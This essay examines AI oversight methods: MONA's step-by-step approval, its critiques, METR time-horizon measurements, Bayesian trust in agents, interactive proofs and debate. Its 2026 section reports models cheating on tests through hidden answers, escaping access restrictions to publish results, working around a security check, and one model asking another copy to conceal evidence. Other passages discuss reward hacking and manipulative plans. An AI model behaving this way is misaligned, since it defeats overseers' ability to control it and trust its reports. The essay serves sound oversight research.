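The assumption that the agent will continue may not hold. Short-sighted training gives the agent no reason to carry out the plan she had in mind when she approved the last step. It takes whichever step she would rate highest now, so the plan continues only if her ratings favor it at each step. If she approves of the copy in March but has forgotten its purpose by April, she may approve of deleting it to save space, and the agent will delete it.

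The third version passes the prediction to someone more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. More good strategies can then win approval. But the traders in a market on the loan decisions might notice that a slanted summary will earn a high reward, and bet on that without telling anyone why. The verifier would then see a high price and reward the slanted summary.

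In the fourth, the verifier finishes the task herself, in a realistic simulation or in the real world, and uses the result as the approval. The agent gets no credit for a hack she is very unlikely to complete. However, the agent can nudge her into completing one without her realising. The frozen decision-maker showed the same weakness when it responded to the tone of the summaries.

In the fifth, the agent itself finishes the task in a simulation, much as in the rollouts used to label mathematical solutions. If the simulation is perfect, this gives the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulation has a small advantage, because the agent gets no credit for exploiting anything the simulation leaves out. For example, if the owner's test copy of the site has no real guests, the developer can't raise his score by pressing real guests for good reviews.

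In the last version, the verifier lets the whole task run in the real world, observes the final reward, and calculates each step's approval from it. This is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning and has no safety benefit. Farquhar and colleagues left measuring how the six versions compare on a realistic task to later work.

### Being fooled in imagination

A verifier who predicts consequences can misjudge them in the same way as one who observes them. Filan put this objection to Lindner, crediting it to a 2020 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. After the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines how the book will continue. The continuation contains pro-AI propaganda, but she likes it, either because it has persuaded her or because she expects the book to sell. So she approves the first paragraph, and the AI gets credit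 for the first step of a long manipulative plan.

Lindner agreed that such a policy could earn the highest possible approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it. The example starts with an AI that already has the plan. An AI without the plan would have to reach it through small changes, each of which looked better to the supervisor than the alternatives.

Filan replied with a case in which small changes are enough. An AI designs chemicals, and one happens to make people slightly woozy and agreeable. The supervisor imagines taking it, predicts she would then approve, and approves now. The AI then has a reason to make the next one a little stronger. Lindner had no answer and said the question was how often a step that earns approval also prepares for a hack.

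Lindner and Filan discussed three kinds of verifier. One who can't foresee that a step will lead to a high reward doesn't approve it, and one who foresees both the reward and the bad way of getting it rejects the step. The method fails when the verifier foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. Lindner thought this was rare in a person thinking a plan through, but accepted that it could happen with a prediction market. Filan thought it might be common when an agent proposes to set up something else that pursues a goal, such as a company. The owner might correctly predict that the company will make money without foreseeing that it will do so by cheating its customers.

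Approval and reward can even be made equivalent on paper. Take any fixed set of approval scores, one for each step in each state, and pay the agent for each step

reward = approval of this step − highest approval available for the next step,

with nothing subtracted at the last step. Then train it on the total in the ordinary way. If the agent always takes the step with the highest approval, what it loses by the subtraction after one step it gets back at the next. From any point on, its total is the approval of its next step, minus whatever it loses later by taking steps with less than the highest approval. The best policy is therefore the one that MONA aims for. Looking one step ahead is not what makes an agent safe, since training that looks all the way ahead could produce the same behaviour. The safety has to come from how the verifier arrives at her scores.

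One reason to prefer approval is that its errors may do less damage. Suppose the hotel's booking counter has a fault that adds a thousand bookings whenever someone restarts the server at midnight. If the owner rewards total bookings, training favours every earlier step that makes a midnight restart more likely, such as getting the server password. If she rates the steps instead, she would have to see some point in each one to reward it. But this helps only if her errors on different steps are independent. If she trusts a forecast based on the faulty counter, the same mistake raises her ratings of the password, the schedule and the restart, as happened with the frozen model in the loan task.

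### Cooperation between an agent's steps

Steven Byrnes criticised the idea behind MONA before the method had that name, in an essay now called *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He accepts that the idea solves the narrow problem it is meant for, in which an AI happens to gain a little power or influence that its supervisors don't notice, does better as a result, and learns from the reward to do more of the same.

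A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay raises a different doubt, based on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were settling what every system with the same decision procedure will do. At step 5, such an agent might reason that if it prepares a hack for step 6, its earlier self, reasoning in the same way, will have prepared one for step 5. Each step could then benefit from the one before. The theorem about incentives doesn't exclude this, because it applies to one decision at a time, with the others held fixed.

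Training discourages such cooperation when a step earns less approval than it could have because it helps a later one. Byrnes concedes this, provided that the training is set up properly. But training does nothing to discourage preparation that doesn't reduce approval. Byrnes worries more that the agent may come to care about the future for reasons that never reduce its approval during training.

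### The price of approving only what the verifier understands

Byrnes thinks that training a very advanced AI this way could limit its capabilities so much that it could do nothing significant. His argument assumes that such systems will learn somewhat like human brains do, and he says that people with other expectations may reach other conclusions.

He asks the reader to imagine writing an email while firmly believing that the world will end just before it is sent, and that their boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. Careless employees still care a little about next week's meeting, but the agent in this training does not, so only the verifier's approval connects its steps to the project's success.

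The verifier therefore has to judge whether a step is better than the alternatives, as well as whether it is reasonable. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be exactly the right question, but for training to favour it, the verifier has to rate it above a thousand or a million similar questions that would not advance the design. She might have to redo much of the project herself to do that.

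Steps that gather information are harder still to judge, because their usefulness depends on what the agent already knows. Another of Byrnes's agents asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure of a rule that it may already know. The verifier can only reward purchases that seem likely to help, so the agent learns to propose those. Asking the agent to explain itself helps somewhat, but training rewards the explanation for being convincing. Byrnes expects such explanations to drift toward manipulation where the verifier can't check them, although he considers this much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping an AI escape.

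Some steps are good for reasons the verifier can't see. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, the program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Filan was less sure. He recalled that Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and that commentators began to see its point. Other surprising moves by Go programs make sense to people once they look about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts about two hundred. Lindner added that a team of experts debating a move might approve one that none of them would have played.

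Lindner was also more optimistic than Byrnes about research. He often recognises a student's proposal as a great idea he would not have had himself, so he expects that an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. Byrnes's argument is strongest for small steps deep inside a project, such as the question to the bolt supplier, whereas Lindner's example is a complete proposal written for someone outside the project to judge.

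The size of the step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the verifier can evaluate accurately, but want it to be safely smaller than any step that would let the agent do unacceptable harm. A larger step gives the agent more room to work out things nobody had thought of, but also more room for a hack within the step, which MONA does nothing to prevent.

The three experiments give little evidence of how much performance MONA would sacrifice with a sound reward, because Farquhar and colleagues deliberately gave each task a flawed one. On the coding task, the MONA agents earned less of the flawed reward but wrote better programs. With a sound reward, earning less would mean doing the task worse. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still mostly notice and correct. They proposed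 it for later systems whose hacks people might miss.

Filan suggested using Go, where the outcome check is perfect, to measure how much performance is lost with MONA. Someone could train a program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and see how much better than the amateur it became. In theory it should end up at least as good as the amateur if the approval accurately predicts how the amateur would do from each position, but how much better is unknown. Lindner thought a graduate student could run the experiment.

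## When the agent does not follow through

When the hotel owner approves the copying of the old reservations, she has in mind a continuation in which the developer converts the copy, tests the new site and then gives up his access to the guest records. The developer *follows through* if he actually does these things. He might not follow through because he turns out to be unable to convert the records, because he takes better-paid work instead, or because he intends to finish differently, for example by keeping the guest list to sell.

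In each case, he is not the developer her certificate assumed, but how much she can find out beforehand varies. A developer who can't convert records has probably failed at it before, so his earlier jobs are a good guide. Whether a capable developer will bother depends on his other work this month, which his record shows less well. A developer who wants the guest list has a reason to look reliable until he gets it, so his record may not reveal his intentions.

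### An agent that cannot finish

If an agent performs each step with 99% accuracy, its errors are independent, and none are repaired, its chance of finishing a 50-step task is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For a 200-step task, the chance is about 13%. To finish 50 steps nine times out of ten, the agent could fail on only about one step in 475.

With ten steps left, the same agent finishes 90% of the time, so a certificate for an early step depends much more on follow-through than one for a late step. If the agent catches and fixes half of its mistakes, it completes the 50 steps more often, about 78% of the time.

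*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed a way to measure how far an AI agent gets before it fails. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long human experts typically take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the equivalent for an 80% success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes both. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o had a 50% horizon of about six minutes but an 80% horizon of 57 seconds.

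A constant error rate would explain only part of this gap. It would make the 80% horizon ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, which would put GPT-4o's 80% horizon at nearly two minutes. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only that the agent succeeds half the time can't tell whether her task is one it always fails, in which case trying again won't help.

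Shortening the task may not help much either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and finds that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. If that holds for the owner's job, splitting a half-hour task into ten three-minute pieces could leave each piece almost as likely to fail as the whole.

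Recent models can complete much longer tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the ratio were the same as for GPT-4o, Sol's 80% horizon would be under two hours. METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends. It doesn't consider its estimate for Sol robust, because the figure depends on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated. The measurements are also weaker for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the other durations.

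An owner who wants 99% reliability has even less evidence to rely on. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. If the error rate is constant, a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts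 based on METR's horizons overstate what agents do in real jobs. He says the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

The tasks originally used to measure agents' horizons are self-contained and have automatic checks. The hotel's website depends on guests, a payment company and an owner who sometimes changes her mind, so she should expect less from an agent than its horizon suggests.

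### A partner with a mistaken picture of the world

A skilled developer can also fail because he is wrong about something the owner knows. Suppose the payment company takes three weeks to approve a new hotel, but he thinks it takes a day. Both want the site to open on the first of June. If the owner leaves the application to him and plans as though he knew about the three weeks, he will apply too late.

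In 2017, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, calculated how much such a plan can lose. Their two agents want the same thing but disagree about how likely each action is to lead to each result. The first has the right probabilities and commits to a policy. The second then does what looks best according to its own, wrong probabilities. If the first agent plans as though the second shared its view, the pair falls short of the best it could have achieved by at most

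2γd / (1 − γ)².

Here *d* is the largest disagreement between the two agents about what happens next. Their disagreement for a given state and pair of actions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each possible next state. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the previous step's.

With γ = 0.95, the value in the paper's simulations, the bound is 760*d*. The total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the bound guarantees nothing once *d* is above 0.026. *d* reaches 0.026 when the two agents' probabilities for a single yes-or-no event differ by 1.3 percentage points.

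A second bound is more useful because it depends on what the mistaken agent does. It multiplies the difference between his choices and the planned ones by his *influence*, the most his choice can change what happens next. A developer who is wrong about the payment company does no damage if the owner submits the application herself.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues also simulated a car that an AI drives and a human can take over at a penalty. The human overestimates the risk of accidents and so prefers lanes that are too slow. An AI that planned around a correct model of this error did considerably better than one designed as if the human judged the risk correctly. When the penalty was low, the car did worse with the second AI than it would have done by following the human's mistaken judgement, because the human kept overriding the AI and incurring the penalty. However, the first AI had an exact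 model of the human's errors, and few owners know a developer's errors that well.

### An agent that could finish but will not

Philosophers have a standard case of an agent who can finish a task but won't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces it to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's influential paper *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986) also discusses it.

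Professor Procrastinate is invited to write a review. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes it, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't, because then nobody will. If he declines, someone less suited will do an adequate job. He has the time and the knowledge to write it, but if he accepted, he would freely keep putting it off and never write it. Should he accept?

*Possibilists* answer yes. They hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best course open to him, and Procrastinate's best course begins with accepting. The main objection is that if he takes this advice, the worst outcome follows, even when someone's life depends on the review. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline, given that he isn't going to write.

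*Actualists* answer no. They judge an act by what the person would actually do afterwards, and Procrastinate would not write the review after accepting. The main objection is that this lets Procrastinate escape a duty merely by being the sort of person who neglects it. The encyclopedia gives a harsher example, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualism implies that he should kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

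Jackson and Pargetter were actualists and held that Procrastinate ought to decline. They accepted that he also ought to accept and write, taken as a single option, although he can't do both. They replied that if he did accept and write, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline.

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this answer needs a definite fact about what he would do. Suppose he is only very unlikely to write the review. Even if he accepts and does write it, his writing it was still very unlikely when he accepted. The essay concludes that he ought to decline, even though it would be good if he accepted and wrote the review. A later paper, *Probabilism*, also gives up the definite fact by treating the future as open, and argues that this resolves the conflicting intuitions on the two sides.

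The hotel owner doesn't need to settle the dispute, because she is in the position of Procrastinate's adviser. Possibilists can agree that an adviser who knows Procrastinate won't write the review should tell him to decline, since the adviser can't write it for him. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compared this to a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. So on either view, the owner can plan around what the developer is likely to do.

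Doing so may still hurt her, because if she gives him an easier job each time he neglects a hard one, he learns that neglecting hard jobs gets him easier ones. This is the practical version of the complaint that actualism excuses lazy people from their obligations.

In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Apathetic Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for giving to charity. He could donate his spare money tomorrow after either evening, with equally good results, but he would do so only if he had read Singer. Possibilism permits both choices. A verifier who rates first steps by their best possible continuation would likewise give them the same score, although only one leads to a donation.

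### How likely follow-through has to be

Let *b* be the value of the result if the agent takes the first step and follows through, *l* the value if it takes the step and doesn't follow through, and *m* the value of not starting. If *p* is the probability of follow-through after the first step, taking that step has an expected value of *pb* + (1 − *p*)*l*. This is better than not starting when

*pb* + (1 − *p*)*l* > *m*.

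Subtracting *l* from both sides gives *p*(*b* − *l*) > *m* − *l*, and so the first step is justified when

*p* > (*m* − *l*) / (*b* − *l*).

If writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0, Procrastinate should accept only if he is more than 50% likely to write it. A possibilist in effect treats this probability as 1 whenever the agent is able to finish.

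Suppose the developer rewrites the hotel's records in place. The result is worth 100 if he finishes and 0 if he doesn't, and the old site is worth 50, so the threshold is also 50%. He finishes 60% of such jobs, which gives the owner a small reason to let him start. If a failed conversion would also lose her the summer's bookings, so that *l* is −100, the threshold rises to 150/200, or 75%, and she should keep the old site. The agent that completes 50 steps 61% of the time would also pass the first threshold and fail the second. As *l* falls further, the threshold approaches 100%.

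The formula uses the probability that applies after the owner has approved the step, and her approval can change it. If she pays the whole fee when she approves the copy, the developer has less reason to do the rest.

### Harmless steps toward a harmful ending

Suppose the developer asks to read the guest records so he can convert them. Two weeks later, he asks for permission to send email in the hotel's name, to test the booking confirmations. Then he asks for permission to issue refunds, to test cancellations. A good developer might need all of this access and would give it up when the site opened. For each request, the owner asks whether the job would end well if the developer did the rest correctly, and each time the answer is yes.

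The table gives illustrative values for the possible outcomes of each request. The last column applies the threshold formula, assuming the owner could instead stop the job, withdraw all access and keep the old site, which is worth 50.

| Access the developer has | Value if he finishes correctly | Value if he misuses the access | Follow-through needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest records | 100 | −100 | 75% |
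| Guest records and email | 100 | −300 | 87.5% |
| Guest records, email and refunds | 100 | −900 | 95% |

The second column never changes, so checks that assume a correct continuation can't show her that the possible loss has grown ninefold. She would have to look at what someone else could do from the same state, because a state is acceptable only under the policy assumed in the certificate.

The checks also don't determine when the agent gives up his access. As long as work remains, a correct continuation can include giving it up later, so the owner can truthfully certify one more step. The agent can therefore keep all his access through a long series of correct certificates and misuse it before the step at which he should have given it up. He need not have planned this from the start, since he may have made every request honestly and felt tempted only once he had all the access.

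### The backward induction paradox

Game theorists have long argued about a similar assumption, that everyone will play correctly from any point in a game, however the game got there. Their usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1981. In a short version, Ann and Ben take turns, starting with Ann, and each can stop the game or pass. The payoffs depend on when the game stops.

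| How the game ends | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at turn 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben stops at turn 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ann stops at turn 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben stops at turn 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 4 |

At turn 4, Ben gets 5 by stopping and 4 by passing, so he stops. Ann can foresee this at turn 3, where she gets 4 by stopping and 3 by passing, so she stops. For the same reason, Ben stops at turn 2, to get 3 instead of 2, and Ann stops at turn 1, to get 2 instead of 1. Backward induction gives Ann 2 and Ben 0, although both would do much better if neither ever stopped.

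The paradox appears when Ann passes at turn 1. The argument that Ben should now stop assumes that Ann is rational and will stop at turn 3. But by the same argument, a rational Ann would never have passed. If Ben concludes that she tends to pass, he may do better to pass as well. He gets 3 if he stops now, but if he passes, he gets 5 if she passes again and 2 if she doesn't, so passing is better if he thinks the chance that she passes again is more than one in three. If Ann expects him to reason like this, she has a good reason to pass at turn 1, and the original argument no longer holds.

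Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995) by proving that in games like this one, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction result. Common knowledge of rationality means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that they know it, and so on. Aumann's definition of a rational player covers what the player would do at every turn, including turns the game never reaches. Since Ann stops at once, Ben never sees a move that contradicts what he knows. Aumann did not claim that real players have common knowledge of rationality.

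Ken Binmore had objected to this kind of reasoning in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987). Ann's reason for stopping depends on what Ben would do if she passed, which depends on how he would interpret a move that the theory rules out. He might see it as a mistake she won't repeat, or as a sign of how she will play from now on. Assuming that both players are rational doesn't settle which interpretation he would choose.

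Philip Reny, in *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (1993), showed that in most such games the players can't hold a common belief in each other's rationality at every turn. In the centipede game, they can't still hold it after Ann first passes. Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden made a related argument in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989), about two players who choose whether to cooperate in each of a known number of rounds. Even if the players begin with a common belief in each other's rationality, neither is entitled to assume that they would still hold it whatever he did. If one player unexpectedly cooperated, the common belief could break down, and the other player might then cooperate too.

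These objections don't refute Aumann's proof, but they do count against using its assumption after a move that contradicts it, which is the situation Ben faces at turn 2. The problem doesn't arise in the counting game, because a player who leaves a multiple of four can win whatever the opponent does. It does arise for the hotel owner, because her result depends on what this developer does next.

### An odd step as evidence about the agent

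Suppose the developer asks for every guest's home address while building the payment page. One correct continuation is for him to test the billing form with the addresses and then delete them. A certificate that assumes correct play therefore accepts the step, even if the request is a reason to distrust him.

The owner can take the request into account with Bayes' rule. Say she began 95% sure that he was reliable. A reliable developer would make such a request on 1% of jobs and an unreliable one on 30%. The probability that he is reliable is now

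(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30) = 0.0095 / 0.0245 ≈ 0.39.

Suppose that a reliable developer follows through 95% of the time and an unreliable one 20%. Before the request, the owner could put the chance of follow-through at 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 91%. Afterwards it is 49%, just below the 50% threshold from the review example. With those stakes, she should no longer approve a next step that she should have approved before the request, even though the website has not changed.

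A second request as odd as the first would lower her trust to about 2%, if the two requests are independent for each kind of developer. Normal behaviour restores trust slowly. If a reliable developer behaves normally at 99% of steps and an unreliable one at 70%, her trust returns to 95% only after ten normal steps following the first odd one. Trust should recover even more slowly if an unreliable developer knows she is watching and behaves normally on purpose.

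The result depends heavily on how often good developers surprise her. If a reliable developer would ask for the addresses on 10% of jobs instead of 1%, her trust falls only to 86%. An owner who doesn't know how developers work may be surprised by many sensible steps, just as experts first thought AlphaGo's famous move was a mistake. She needs some experience of how good developers behave before she can treat her surprise as evidence.

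### Agents that broke the rules in 2026

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an agent's record can depend on whether the evaluator accepts how it completed its tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In two of its examples, Sol obtained information about hidden tests and found hidden code that contained the expected answer. Using its basic agent program, METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested.

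METR's estimate of 11.3 hours counts these runs as failures. If METR counts them as successes, Sol's 50% horizon rises to more than 270 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remain for several of the most informative long tasks. A verifier who saw only whether the final result passed would therefore think the agent's horizon was more than 270 hours, when its horizon for work done by permitted means was perhaps a twentieth as long.

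METR notes that the wording of a task and the program that runs the model can also affect how often it cheats, so the rate could differ in ordinary use. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. In its documentation for the model, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World reported.

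A month later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described problems with a different model, which OpenAI had built to work alone for very long periods and was using internally on a limited scale. On one task, the user had told the model to report its results only on an internal channel, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for public submissions. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it from outside systems, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up at that point. They had stayed within their limits partly because they were not capable or persistent enough to get out, and the new model's greater ability to finish tasks removed that safeguard.

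In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it worked around the check and openly explained that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that "each step can look acceptable on its own" while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company paused access to the model, then restored limited access after adding safeguards that monitor the whole task. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

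Some of these failures may have been lapses of memory. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its instructions for longer. A developer who forgets that he must delete the guest list puts the owner in as much danger as one who means to keep it, but a reminder may be enough for the developer who forgot.

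Neither organisation says how often its model exceeds its instructions on ordinary jobs, so an owner can't take a value of *p* from their reports. METR did find it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to catch it, since this suggests that they would notice worse tendencies too. It warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Sol already reasoned about METR's test environment, and the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If an unreliable agent can look normal at 99% of its steps, as a reliable one does, the owner can't tell which one she has, however many normal steps she sees.

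## Checks that do not assume a trustworthy agent

If a developer's record can't show the hotel owner whether he is reliable, she needs checks that work even if he isn't. She could use a mathematical test that a liar would almost certainly fail, bring in a rival who gains by exposing bad steps, or keep a way to stop the job without the developer's help. Each of these either works for fewer tasks than trusting him or costs more.

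### Questioning a prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful *prover* who may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) credit the idea to Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, who in the 1980s extended the ordinary notion of a proof by letting the verifier ask randomly chosen questions.

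The sum-check protocol checks the total of a polynomial's values over every combination of inputs that are 0 or 1. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) credits it to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. MIT's example uses the polynomial f(x, y) = x + y and keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. The four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the true total is 4. Suppose a dishonest prover claims the total is 5.

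In round 1, the verifier asks for a formula in x for the sum over both values of y. The true formula is x + (x + 1) = 2x + 1. It gives 1 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, which add up to 4, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover instead sends 3x + 1, which gives 1 and 4, for a total of 5. The verifier confirms the total, then picks a random x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 16 there, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The prover now has to defend a smaller claim, that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 2.

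In round 2, the verifier asks for a formula for f(5, y). The true formula is 5 + y, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 7, and the prover needs them to add up to 2. So the prover sends the constant 1. The verifier picks a random y, say 2. The claim is now that f(5, 2) = 1, which she can check herself. She gets 5 + 2 = 7, which is 0 modulo 7, so she rejects the claim.

The prover had two chances to avoid detection. The formulas 3x + 1 and 2x + 1 agree at x = 0, so if the verifier had picked 0, the prover could have told the truth from then on. In round 2, the verifier would have missed the lie by picking y = 3, because 5 + y then equals 1 modulo 7. Each of these picks had a one in seven chance, so the prover would have avoided detection with probability 1/7 + (6/7 × 1/7), or about 27%.

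In general, two different formulas of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the number system, called a field, has |F| elements, a lie survives each round with probability at most *d*/|F|. Adding this up over *n* variables limits the chance of deceiving the verifier to

*nd*/|F|.

For a polynomial with 20 variables, degree 3 in each, and a field of about 2^61 elements, the bound is 60/2^61, or about 2.6 × 10^-17. The prover must add about a million values, while the verifier checks 20 short formulas and computes one value.

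*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains why this works by reasoning backward from the final check. If the last value is right, the last formula was almost certainly right, because a wrong formula would match the correct one at only a few points. If that formula was right, so was the claim it supported, and so on back to the original total. A certificate for one of the developer's steps has the same structure, but it links the stages by assumptions about what he will do rather than by facts about polynomials. The verifier never has to rely on the prover's intentions, because the prover must send each formula before learning the random point, and she computes the last value without help.

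The method is useful for much more than checking sums. MIT describes it as the main ingredient in Adi Shamir's proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir's prover may need exponentially more time than the computation. A later protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum keeps the prover's work manageable and makes verification fast for computations that split into few successive layers.

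Some problems have simpler proofs. To show that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, a prover can point out that 12 divides both and that 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. Any number that divides 84 and 36 must then divide 12, so none can be larger. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to answer such questions and prove its answers to a fixed program. It answered 98.6% correctly and proved 96.7%, while a model trained only to answer got 99.8% right. Users of the model that gives proofs can discard any answer it fails to prove, while users of the other know only that it is usually right.

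### Why the hotel's website has no such proof

In the sum-check example, x and y could be only 0 or 1, but the verifier asked about x = 5, where the polynomial still has a value. But if 1 means that a guest has booked and 0 means that she hasn't, there is no fact about how the website treats a guest whose status is 5. To use the protocol, the owner would need an exact mathematical description of a working site that was also defined at values like 5.

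Even ordinary numerical programs are poorly suited to the sum-check protocol, because it requires exact results and computers round most of their arithmetic. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the protocol to claims that a total is approximately right. The protection is stronger when the prover's error is large relative to the verifier's tolerance.

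These checks are harder to apply when a task depends on human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can inspect. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If a result depends on 10,000 judgements and a mistake in any one would change it, the verifier has to check all 10,000.

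Chen and colleagues found a way around this for computations whose result stays the same when a fraction ε of the judgements are wrong. The prover first commits to all the judgements cryptographically, so that it can't alter them later, and then proves that the result follows from them. The verifier picks 2/ε of the judgements at random and compares them with real human answers. If ε is 5%, she checks 40, whether the total is a thousand or a million. When more than 5% are false, her chance of missing them all is at most 0.95^40, or 13%. Checking 90 would reduce it to 1%.

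They argue that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't help with their paper's opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one. Three wrong answers on the same passage are enough to approve a bad clause, so the result is guaranteed only if at most two of the 5,000 answers are wrong. That makes ε 0.0004 and 2/ε 5,000, the total number of judgements. Checking a website's security has the same problem, because a single bad line of code can let an attacker in.

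The verifier in this protocol also needs a description of the computation, even though she can't carry it out. An owner who can't code doesn't know how to describe the task, and Chen and colleagues leave open how a verifier could check it in that case.

### Setting an opponent on the agent

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a human judges who won. In the counting game, a spectator who knows that both players are perfect can learn who had a forced win by watching one game, without looking at the other 223,316. The argument for debate is similar, with statements as the moves. A debater with the right answer can meet every objection, while one with the wrong answer must eventually say something the opponent can show to be false. If both argue perfectly, the judge has to check only the final statement.

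In theory, debate can settle the same class of problems as Shamir's interactive proofs, and it still works when the steps require human judgement. Suppose an agent claims to have carried out a long task without error. The opponent names the half of the record that contains a mistake, then the half of that half, and so on, until one step is left for the judge to examine. This takes seven rounds for a 66-step run and 20 for a million steps.

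*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. The reviewing system claims that a function returns a wrong value, and the coding system defends the function by tracing it. The reviewer disputes what a library does at one step of the trace, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. A human can check the version number without understanding the rest.

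An opponent can also challenge the steps that a certificate assumes will follow. When the developer asks for permission to issue refunds, the opponent can point out that the developer could use it to refund his own card.

Debate requires a second capable system that really opposes the first. Chen and colleagues object that it needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that the original proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, which is a reason not to assume that the two systems will oppose each other.

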